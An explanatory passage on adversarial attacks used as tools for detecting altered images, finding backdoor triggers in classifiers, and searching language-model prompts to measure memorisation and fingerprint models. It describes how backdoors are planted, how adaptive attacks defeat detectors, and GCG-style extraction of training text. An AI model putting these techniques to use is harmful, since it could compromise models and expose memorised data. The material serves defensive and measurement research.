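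| Network | BIG | AGI | MFABA, signed steps | MFABA, gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.484 | 0.463 | 0.537 | 0.541 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.291 | 0.370 | 0.321 | 0.324 |
| VGG-16 | 0.227 | 0.291 | 0.281 | 0.286 |

Changing the step made almost no difference to the score, but two attributions can score equally well and still highlight different pixels. On ResNet-50, AGI did better than BIG by this measure but worse in the test with boxes, so the ranking of these methods depends on how researchers measure quality.

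The choice of boundary point should matter less for adversarially trained networks. Wang and colleagues prove that if the gradient changes slowly around an image, the gradient at the image is close to the normal of the nearest boundary. Ordinary integrated gradients start from a fixed image, such as a black one. On ImageNet, their average difference from BIG was 17.07 for an ordinary network and 0.69 for one adversarially trained with an L2 budget of 3. Some of that drop could come from smaller gradients in the second network, because Wang and colleagues didn't scale the attributions to the same length before comparing them.

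## Does the attack change the detection of tampered inputs and models?

Adversarial attacks can also help detect tampered inputs and models. The operator of an image-recognition service can attack each incoming image and record how much work it takes to change the label. An unusual result suggests someone has already altered the image. A similar search across a model's labels can reveal a backdoor, a hidden behaviour in which a particular pattern makes the model give one label.

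Tests for tampered inputs and tests for tampered models both work with gradients or with labels alone, although the label-only versions need far more queries and are usually a little less accurate. For tampered images, the detection rate depends more on which attack altered the image than on which attack the test uses to measure it.

### Attacking an image a second time

Many attacks leave the altered image just past the decision boundary, so a second attack can very easily change the label again. In the earlier classifier, f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, the original point (2, 1) is a distance of 1 from the boundary, while DeepFool's adversarial example is 0.02 from it.

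Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Attack as Defense*, built a detector on this difference. They first estimated boundary distances with CLEVER, a method based on the size of the gradients around an image. On CIFAR-10, the average distance was 0.39 for normal images, 0.27 for FGSM examples and 0.0005 for Carlini-Wagner examples. But CLEVER took about 19 minutes per image, so they instead counted the iterations a second attack needed to succeed.

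The researchers tried eight attacks as tools for detection. FGSM was useless because it always takes one step. Carlini-Wagner gave unstable results, probably because it keeps searching for a smaller perturbation after it has succeeded. They kept four attacks: the basic iterative method (BIM) under the L-infinity norm, BIM under the L2 norm, JSMA, which uses gradients to choose a few pixels to change at a time, and the label-only Boundary Attack.

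The Boundary Attack starts from an image that already has a different label from the image being tested, so it needs its own stopping rule. Zhao and colleagues stopped it when the mean squared change per pixel value fell below 0.02. For a CIFAR-10 image, that is an L2 distance of 7.8, about 20 times the average boundary distance that CLEVER gave for normal images. The number of steps therefore measures how quickly the random walk approaches the tested image, which is only loosely related to the boundary distance.

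The table shows the AUC for one CIFAR-10 network. Each row is an attack used to alter the images, and each column is an attack used to measure them.

| Altered by | BIM | BIM, L2 | JSMA | Boundary Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.712 | 0.647 | 0.654 | 0.698 |
| BIM | 0.864 | 0.861 | 0.856 | 0.828 |
| JSMA | 0.955 | 0.953 | 0.946 | 0.945 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.991 | 0.983 |

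The AUC varied by about 0.3 depending on which attack altered the images, but by at most 0.065 depending on which attack was used to measure them. FGSM examples were the hardest to detect, partly because the network was only 80% accurate and normal images were also easy to attack. On a better CIFAR-10 network, the AUC for FGSM examples was 0.87 to 0.90.

Across all datasets, BIM beat the Boundary Attack in 18 of 21 comparisons. The gap was usually below 0.05, though it reached 0.12 for Carlini-Wagner examples on MNIST. The three exceptions were all on ImageNet, where BIM needed about one query for an altered image and four for a normal one, too few to show fine differences in distance.

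The next table shows what detection requires. This detector needs only normal images for calibration and flags any image with an unusually low count.

| Dataset | Measured by | Queries, altered image | Queries, normal image | Altered images caught | Normal images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | BIM | 16 | 148 | 99.8% | at least 89.7% |
| MNIST | Boundary Attack | 92 | 319 | 88.2% | at least 89.7% |
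| CIFAR-10 | BIM | 14 | 65 | 93.0% | at least 74.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Boundary Attack | 252 | 744 | 87.7% | at least 74.0% |
| ImageNet | BIM | 1 | 4 | 95.2% | 89.6% |
| ImageNet | Boundary Attack | 143 | 451 | 93.9% | 88.0% |

A service will mostly receive normal images, so the computation they require and the false-positive rate matter most. If one CIFAR-10 image in 1,000 were altered and a detector using BIM wrongly flagged 26% of normal images, it would raise about 280 false alarms for each altered image it caught.

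A model's owner can compute its gradients, so they have little reason to use the Boundary Attack. Zhao and colleagues suggest it for when the model has to stay private, such as when an outside company does the checking.

### When the attacker knows about the test

An attacker can make the second attack slower by moving the image further past the boundary. Zhao and colleagues tested this by raising κ, the margin by which the target class must lead in the Carlini-Wagner attack. On MNIST, raising κ from 0 to 8 increased the iterations needed for the second attack from about 1 to 43, while the perturbation's L2 length grew only from 1.71 to 2.53.

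The BIM detector still caught every MNIST example up to κ = 15 and missed about 3% at κ = 20. The researchers then added an autoencoder, a network that reconstructs its input and tends to do so poorly when the image has a large perturbation. The autoencoder alone missed 21% of examples at κ = 0 and none at κ = 20, and together the two detectors caught every example. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, adding the BIM detector cut the attack's success rate from 72% to 0% at κ = 0 and kept it at or below 3% at higher values of κ.

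This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers varied only one setting of one attack. A determined attacker would design an attack against both detectors together. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) did this for several combined defences and found them not much harder to evade than their individual parts. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) found that many of the ten detection methods it examined missed adversarial examples even when the attacker didn't know which defence was in use.

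An ordinary fixed-budget attack can also move an input too far past the boundary for this kind of test to detect it. In the two-input example, PGD with ε = 2 ends at (0, −1), which is 1.8 from the boundary. This point would be harder to attack than the original, so the detector would accept it.

### Testing two distances at once

Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, try to catch these deeper examples too. Their detector has two main tests:

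1. Add random noise to the image. Flag it if the class scores change too much.
2. Run a gradient attack on the image. Flag it if the attack needs too many steps.

The second test is the reverse of the one in *Attack as Defense*, which flags images that need too few steps. Yu and colleagues start from the observation that a normal image usually has a boundary close by in a few directions (a short boundary distance) but keeps its label under random noise (a long average-case margin).

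An attacker has to imitate both properties. In the two-input example, suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in each input. DeepFool's example is so close to the boundary that noise changes its label 42% of the time, so the first test flags it. Noise doesn't change the label of a point 3 units past the boundary, but the gradient attack has to move that point three times as far as the original to change its label, so the second test flags it. The attacker has to stop somewhere in between. This is easy with a linear classifier, because a point 1 unit past the boundary would match the original on both tests. Yu and colleagues argue that it is much harder with a deep network, because making an image more stable under noise tends to move it away from the nearby boundaries.

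They tested this with attacks designed to fool the network and the detector at the same time. The table shows detection rates on ImageNet for a PGD-based attack with an L-infinity limit of 0.1, at a false-positive rate of 20% in every column. The combined detector also includes an untargeted version of the second test.

| Attacker's step size | Noise test | Gradient test | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
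| 0.01 | 58.5% | 20.5% | 49.4% |
| 0.03 | 13.2% | 64.9% | 49.0% |
| 0.1 | 6.6% | 72.4% | 61.2% |

As the attack got better at passing the noise test, it got worse at passing the gradient test. The combined detector's detection rate never fell below 49%, whereas an earlier detector caught almost nothing under similar attacks. The pattern was similar with the label-only Boundary Attack, so the conflict between the two tests doesn't depend on the attacker using gradients.

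The detector did much better against attackers who didn't know about it. With a limit of 0.03 and a 5% false positive rate, it caught 97.6% of PGD examples and 98.1% of examples made with the Carlini-Wagner loss.

However, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) later reduced the detection rate to 0% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, within the original perturbation limits. Inputs that pass both tests therefore exist, although the conflict makes them harder to find.

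The same paper also found a problem with the measuring attack, Yu and colleagues' version of PGD. It didn't take the sign of the gradient, so its steps became tiny when the network was confident. Two images equally far from the boundary could therefore need very different numbers of steps, so the step count was not a good substitute for distance. The paper suggests that standard PGD would probably have made a better detector.

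### What if a different attack altered the image?

Carlini-Wagner stops near the decision boundary, while PGD goes well past it. A detector that checks only for unusual closeness to the boundary, or only for unusually high confidence, may therefore lose accuracy when the attacker changes methods.

Recent research on detection doesn't always compare attacks that need different kinds of access to the model. *AdvScan* (2026), which detects adversarial examples from a device's power use, focuses on FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner, all of which use gradients.

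*Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (Morimoto, Morita and Ono, 2026) presents a method for recovering the original label of an image that a detector has already flagged. The method attacks the image again until its label changes, then uses the new label as a guess at the original. In tests on untargeted examples from seven attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, it recovered the right label for at least 91% of examples in every case, and for at least 99% of those from HopSkipJump. Using BIM, DeepFool or a version of FGSM for the second attack changed the success rate by at most 3.4 percentage points.

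HopSkipJump's examples are easy to push back across the decision boundary because the attack uses binary search to return to it in every round. On ImageNet, the examples had an average L2 distance of 23 from the original images, but BIM needed a perturbation of only about 0.0001 to change their labels again. Stopping HopSkipJump early makes its perturbations much longer, but would therefore do little to hide its examples from a test that measures distance to the boundary. A label-only attack that continues past the boundary, as RayS can, should be harder to detect.

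Targeted examples were harder to correct. On ImageNet, the method recovered 73% to 82% of labels when HopSkipJump targeted the class with the second-highest score, and 52% to 57% when it targeted the fifth. Such examples aren't necessarily harder to detect, because a second attack on such an image may change its label quickly but end in a third class. The quick change would still show that the image was close to a boundary.

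### Searching a model for a hidden trigger

Someone can add a backdoor to a model by tampering with its training data. For instance, they might add a small coloured square, called the trigger, to 10% of the images and label all of those images "bird". The trained model works normally on images without the square but labels almost any image with it as a bird.

If x is the original image, the image with the trigger is

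(1 − m) · x + m · Δ

where m is 1 at the trigger's pixels and 0 elsewhere, and Δ contains the trigger's colours. A detector with access to gradients can try to reconstruct the trigger. For each label t, it searches for the m and Δ that minimise

total loss for label t over many images + β · (size of m)

where β sets the penalty for a large trigger. Most labels need a large patch to take over every image, but a label with a backdoor needs only a small one. The detector then looks for outliers. Suppose the median patch covers 80 pixels, the median deviation from that is 5 pixels, and the patch for "bird" covers 10. The usual anomaly index is 70 / (1.4826 × 5), or 9.4, which is very unusual.

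This search is difficult with labels alone, because estimating a gradient from labels requires an image near the decision boundary, and an image with a guessed patch is rarely near it.

Guo, Li and Liu (2021), in *AEVA*, avoid the problem by searching for an ordinary targeted perturbation of each image. They blend the image with one from the target class to reach the boundary, then estimate the gradient from 200 labels, much as HopSkipJump does. They also penalise the perturbation's L1 norm, which favours changing few values. If the model has a backdoor, the perturbation should be concentrated where the trigger would go. They prove this for a linear model and a simple kernel model as the number of training images with the trigger grows without limit, but not for deep networks.

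AEVA measures how concentrated a perturbation is by dividing each change by the total of all the changes and recording the largest share. In a CIFAR-10 image, the largest share is 0.0003 for a perturbation spread evenly over all 3,072 values and at least 0.021 for one confined to a 4 by 4 square. This measure therefore depends heavily on the attack's norm. FGSM changes almost every value by the same amount, so its largest share would be about the same with or without a backdoor.

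One image isn't enough to tell whether a label has a backdoor, because 47% of the peaks for labels with a backdoor fell within the range for clean labels. If the images are independent, the chance that six such peaks all fall within that range is 0.47⁶, or about 1%. AEVA uses 40 images from each of the other classes, adds up the highest peak from each class, and flags labels whose totals are outliers.

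### Labels against gradients

Guo and colleagues compared AEVA with two methods that need the model's parameters: Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs triggers as described above, and the later DL-TND. The table shows the share of models each method classified correctly, averaged over four ways of adding a backdoor. For a model with a backdoor, the method also had to identify the right label and no others.

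| Dataset | AEVA | Neural Cleanse | DL-TND |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.7% | 95.2% | 99.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 97.0% | 95.4% | 99.6% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 98.0% | 94.8% | 99.3% |

AEVA did better than Neural Cleanse on two of the three datasets, so a label-only method can be competitive. But the two methods also measure different things, so running AEVA with true gradients would better test how much access to the model matters.

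The difference in the number of queries is clearer. To check all ten CIFAR-10 labels, AEVA attacks 3,600 pairs of image and target label. At 200 queries per pair, one round of gradient estimates takes 720,000 queries, and the search needs more than one round. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes, so one round takes 318 million queries, which would take about four months at the limit of 1,800 requests per minute mentioned earlier. AEVA still found most backdoors on Tiny-ImageNet with images from only eight classes, which would reduce each round to about 13 million queries.

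AEVA also has trouble with large backdoor triggers. On Tiny-ImageNet, whose images are 64 by 64 pixels, its accuracy stayed above 70% for triggers smaller than 14 by 14 pixels, but it couldn't identify the affected label with larger ones. A large trigger spreads the perturbation out, which removes the peak that AEVA relies on. Guo and colleagues argue that people would notice such triggers, but that only helps if someone looks at the images.

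Several triggers for the same label cause a similar problem. AEVA's accuracy was 81.7% with two triggers and 48.3% with three. Summing the five largest values in each perturbation, instead of using only the largest, raised accuracy to 93.3% and 88.3%.

When several labels have backdoors, the outlier test becomes less reliable because it assumes that most labels are clean. On CIFAR-10, AEVA worked well only when fewer than three of the ten labels were affected. Guo and colleagues report that existing gradient-based detectors also perform poorly here, so access to gradients doesn't solve the problem.

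## Do the same differences appear in language models?

A language model continues a piece of text called a prompt. Researchers search for prompts that make a model repeat a passage from its training data or give an answer that identifies the model. In a test of memorisation, random search was slightly worse than a gradient method at finding short prompts. This makes a model seem to have memorised less, but the general pattern was the same. In model identification, restricting which words the prompt could contain greatly reduced false matches. No study seems to have compared a gradient method with one that uses only the generated text while keeping everything else the same.

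### Replacing words instead of following a gradient

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. An attack on an image can darken a pixel by 1%, but an attack on a prompt has to replace whole tokens, and one replacement can change the meaning completely. The uses in this section usually have no original prompt to stay close to, so the natural measure of an attack's size is the number of tokens.

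A gradient can still suggest which replacements to try. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProFLingo*, describe the usual method. It represents each position in the prompt as a list with one entry for every token in the vocabulary: 1 for the token that is there and 0 for the rest. The loss is low when the model is likely to produce the target text. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to this list, replacing token a with token b should change the loss by about

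g_b − g_a

Suppose this predicts that one replacement will lower the loss by 0.7 and another by 0.5. The prediction is only reliable for tiny changes, and a replacement is a big one. When the attack runs the model with each replacement, the first may raise the loss by 0.1 and the second may lower it by 0.4. The attack would then keep the second.

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a common attack of this kind, repeats three steps:

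1. Use the gradient to list the most promising replacements at each position.
2. Make many copies of the prompt, each with one random replacement from these lists.
3. Run the model on every copy and keep the one with the lowest loss.

Random search does the same but draws replacements from the whole vocabulary. *Retracing the Past* (2025) uses a version of GCG to extract training data from a model. Each step shortlists 64 replacements per position and tests 256 prompts. With ten tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, those 256 prompts could cover 40% of GCG's shortlist but only 0.08% of all possible replacements.

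*TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) divides current search methods into three groups. The first uses gradients to choose tokens, as GCG does. The second searches over the continuous numbers that represent tokens inside the model, then converts the result back to tokens. The third, zeroth-order methods such as random search, needs only the loss. Zeroth-order methods correspond to score-based attacks on images, because calculating the loss usually requires the model's probabilities. An attack that uses only the generated text corresponds to a decision-based attack.

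### How short a prompt can reproduce a passage?

Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, count a training passage as memorised if a prompt shorter than the passage makes the model reproduce it exactly. Their adversarial compression ratio (ACR) is

ACR = tokens in the passage / tokens in the shortest prompt that produces it

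For example, a four-token prompt produces the 12-token line "To be or not to be, that is the question", which gives an output-to-prompt ratio of 3.

Finding the shortest prompt that works is a minimum-norm problem with length in tokens as the norm. The MiniPrompt algorithm starts with five random tokens and runs GCG for up to 200 steps. If it finds a prompt that works, it tries again with one token fewer. If not, it adds five tokens and allows more steps.

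Nobody can check every possible prompt, so MiniPrompt gives only an upper bound on the length of the shortest one. A weaker search finds longer prompts, which lowers the measured memorisation. If the shortest prompt it found for the Shakespeare line had 12 tokens, the ratio would be 1 and the line wouldn't count as memorised, even though the model was the same.

Schwarzschild and colleagues tested Pythia-1.4B, a small model with public training data. By this measure, the model had memorised 47% of a set of famous quotes but only 11% of paraphrased versions. They never found a prompt shorter than the target for random tokens or for news sentences published after the training data was collected. Results for Wikipedia sentences from the training data fell between those for the news sentences and the quotes.

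They then replaced GCG with random search. The two methods differ only in where the replacement tokens come from, so this is a good test of what the gradient adds. Random search did slightly worse, but the four kinds of text showed the same general pattern. The choice between these methods therefore seems to matter more when judging a passage near the threshold than when comparing kinds of text. They report random search for only one model, so their finding that larger Pythia models memorise more still depends on the GCG results.

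The strength of the search could also change whether unlearning appears to work. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained a model on questions and answers about fictional authors, then trained it to forget 5% of them. After 16 unlearning steps, the model no longer completed any of those answers exactly, but MiniPrompt could still compress a considerable share of them. A weaker search might have missed these, making the unlearning look successful.

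In a smaller test, they told a chat model not to give famous quotes. It refused ordinary requests, but all five quotes they tried still had ratios above 1. (The paper gives average ratios of 6.54 with the instruction and 4.74 without it, but also describes compression as harder with the instruction, so the two figures are probably swapped.)

Unlearning might also make the search harder without removing the text, much as gradient masking hides a nearby decision boundary. *Obliviate* (2025) uses the compression ratio to test models before and after training them not to repeat memorised text. If the ratio falls, also running random search would help show whether the text is harder to elicit or the gradient has just become less useful.

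### Short prompts for text the model never saw

A ratio above 1 doesn't prove memorisation. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) reports a 22-token prompt that makes Llama 2 13B produce a 23-token remark, a ratio of 1.05. A basketball player made the remark in 2026, long after the model's training data ended. The ratio for a famous hockey quote was 1.21.

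They used a different rule for success, though, which required the geometric mean of the target tokens' probabilities to be at least 0.9. At that minimum, the model would produce all 23 tokens in only about 9% of random samples. The result therefore doesn't directly contradict the earlier tests on news sentences, which also used a different model.

Cooper and colleagues changed the rule because the original code often stopped too early. Across 16 runs, they found 11 cases where the code reported success but the model didn't generate the exact target. The search stops as soon as every target token is the most likely one, even by a tiny margin. A small numerical difference between two ways of running the model can then change one token and everything after it. Like DeepFool's images, these prompts end so close to a boundary that a small change can push them back across it.

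Optimised prompts can also contain part of the text they are meant to produce. The prompt for the basketball remark included "worst", "possible" and "scenario", which all appear in the remark. Cooper and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for reused tokens to the prompt's length. If each reused token counted as one extra token, two would lower the ratio from 23/22 to 23/24, which is below 1.

Their main recommendation is to run the same test on similar text that can't have been in the training data. With N comparison texts, the p-value for a passage is

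p = (1 + number of comparison texts that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

With 99 comparison texts, a passage that scores higher than all of them has a p-value of 0.01. If a weak search lowers every ratio by the same factor, the p-value doesn't change, just as scale errors don't change the ranking in a membership test. But a search that works better on some texts than others could distort the result.

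### Searching with generated text alone

*Alpaca against Vicuna* (Kassem, Mahmoud et al., 2024) uses a second language model to write 24 versions of an instruction. Each version is scored by how much the response overlaps with the target passage, with a penalty if the instruction itself contains the passage. The method keeps the version with the best score and repeats this for three rounds. Generated text is more informative than an image label because it can be partly right. A response with 30% overlap is better than one with 20%, even if neither reproduces the whole passage.

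This text-only search recovered more training text than GCG, which improved by only 1% on giving the model the start of each passage. But the comparison doesn't show how much gradients matter, because the methods also differed in their starting prompts and target models. GCG started from the passage's opening words and optimised its prompts on base models. The text-only search started from an instruction that GPT-4 wrote after reading the whole passage, and it mainly targeted models trained to follow instructions. Results were similar when GPT-4 read only the opening, so seeing the ending probably doesn't explain the gap, but the other differences in prompts and models could.

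Researchers can also combine the methods. MiniPrompt can take from a few minutes to about ten hours per passage, so it is impractical for a whole training set. *MemHunter* (2024) instead trains a language model to write the prompts, and GCG can then improve them.

No study seems to have measured the compression ratio using generated text alone. The search would probably need a partial score, such as overlap with the target, because most short prompts produce nothing like the target and an exact-match test would give them all the same score.

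### Prompts that identify a model

*TRAP* (Gubri, Ulmer and colleagues, 2024) identifies a model by asking it for a random number. It uses GCG to find a suffix that makes the owner's model answer with a number chosen in advance, while other models should still answer more or less at random. As with fingerprints for image classifiers, the owner needs gradients only from their own model and can test the suspect service through the text it generates. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B-chat.

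| Digits in the answer | Owner's model gives the chosen number | False matches |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.3% | 0.83% |
| 4 | 95.2% | 0.20% |
| 5 | 76.8% | 0.001% |

Longer numbers reduce false matches but are harder to force. (The last figure is just the probability of guessing five digits, because Gubri and colleagues report whichever is higher, that probability or the observed rate.)

The suffix mustn't contain hints that any model could follow, so Gubri and colleagues remove digits and 445 number-related words from the search. In a separate comparison with four-digit answers, this reduced the rate of false matches from 3.82% to 0.13%. Removing only the digits lowered the rate only to 1.35%, partly because some suffixes spelled out the number. One suffix containing "forty seven" and "XIII" made a different model consistently answer 4713.

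TRAP is fairly robust to changes in how randomly the service samples its words. Within the usual range of settings, the model gave the chosen number at least 81% of the time. System prompts, the hidden instructions a service adds to each conversation, are a bigger problem. TRAP worked with only some of the ones Gubri and colleagues tried, so a failed match is weak evidence that a service uses a different model.

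ProFLingo is also meant to recognise fine-tuned copies. It optimises a prefix that makes the owner's model answer a simple question wrongly, for instance by saying that the sun rises in the north. To limit how much the prefix hints at the wrong answer, ProFLingo builds it from word fragments and excludes that answer's key word. Jin and colleagues compared ProFLingo with GCG and ARCA, another gradient method, using 50 questions for each. The table shows how often other models gave the wrong answers chosen for Llama-2-7B.

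| Models tested | ProFLingo | GCG | ARCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight fine-tuned copies | 18–58% | 20–68% | 16–52% |
| Eight unrelated models | 0–4% | 4–16% | 0–10% |
| Llama-2-13B, a larger model from the same family | 10% | 34% | 18% |

All three methods ranked every copy above every unrelated model, but the gap was widest with ProFLingo, which makes it easier to choose a threshold. With GCG, Llama-2-13B, which is related but not a copy, matched more often than three of the copies. ProFLingo had a similar problem with the Mistral family, where Mistral-7B-v0.2 gave 70% of the answers chosen for version 0.1, more than any fine-tuned copy did. Jin and colleagues argue that this hardly matters because only the original owner could train such a similar model.

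ARCA was at a disadvantage because it optimised its prompts for one chat template (the fixed text that a service puts around the user's message), while the other two methods used two templates. On the original model, changing the template lowered ARCA's success rate to as little as 54%, while the others stayed at 90% or above. The number of templates may therefore explain more of the difference than the search algorithm.

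Fine-tuning weakens these prompts quickly at first. ProFLingo's success rate on Llama-2-7B fell from 96% to 62% after 800 training examples. The decline slowed after about 40,000 examples. The lowest rate over 240,000 examples was 24%, well above the 4% maximum for unrelated models.

A later method, *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025), chooses the stopping point more deliberately. It optimises a suffix so that the owner's model gives one word only a slightly higher probability than another, which should make the prompt specific to that model. A separate term in the loss is meant to keep that word more probable after the model is changed. AnaFP aims for the same balance between specificity and robustness in image classifiers.

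Someone without the owner's model can't compute these gradients, but may still be able to identify a service by asking it ordinary questions. *Attacks and Defenses Against LLM Fingerprinting* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to choose the most informative questions from a pool of 50. *AdaptPrint* (2026) bases its questions on the service's earlier responses, and reports better results than previous black-box methods across varied system prompts and sampling settings.

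*Reading Between the Lines* (2025) is closer to HopSkipJump because it estimates gradients from a model's outputs. It notes that black-box fingerprints have been less reliable than those that inspect a suspect model's parameters, since generated text varies more. However, this compares types of access to the suspect model, not the ways an owner finds the prompts.

Researchers could test the search itself by optimising TRAP's suffixes with both GCG and a text-only method, using the same word filter and number of model runs. Ben-Tov and Sharif have built software that lets researchers swap the search method while keeping the model and objective fixed, which should make such comparisons easier.
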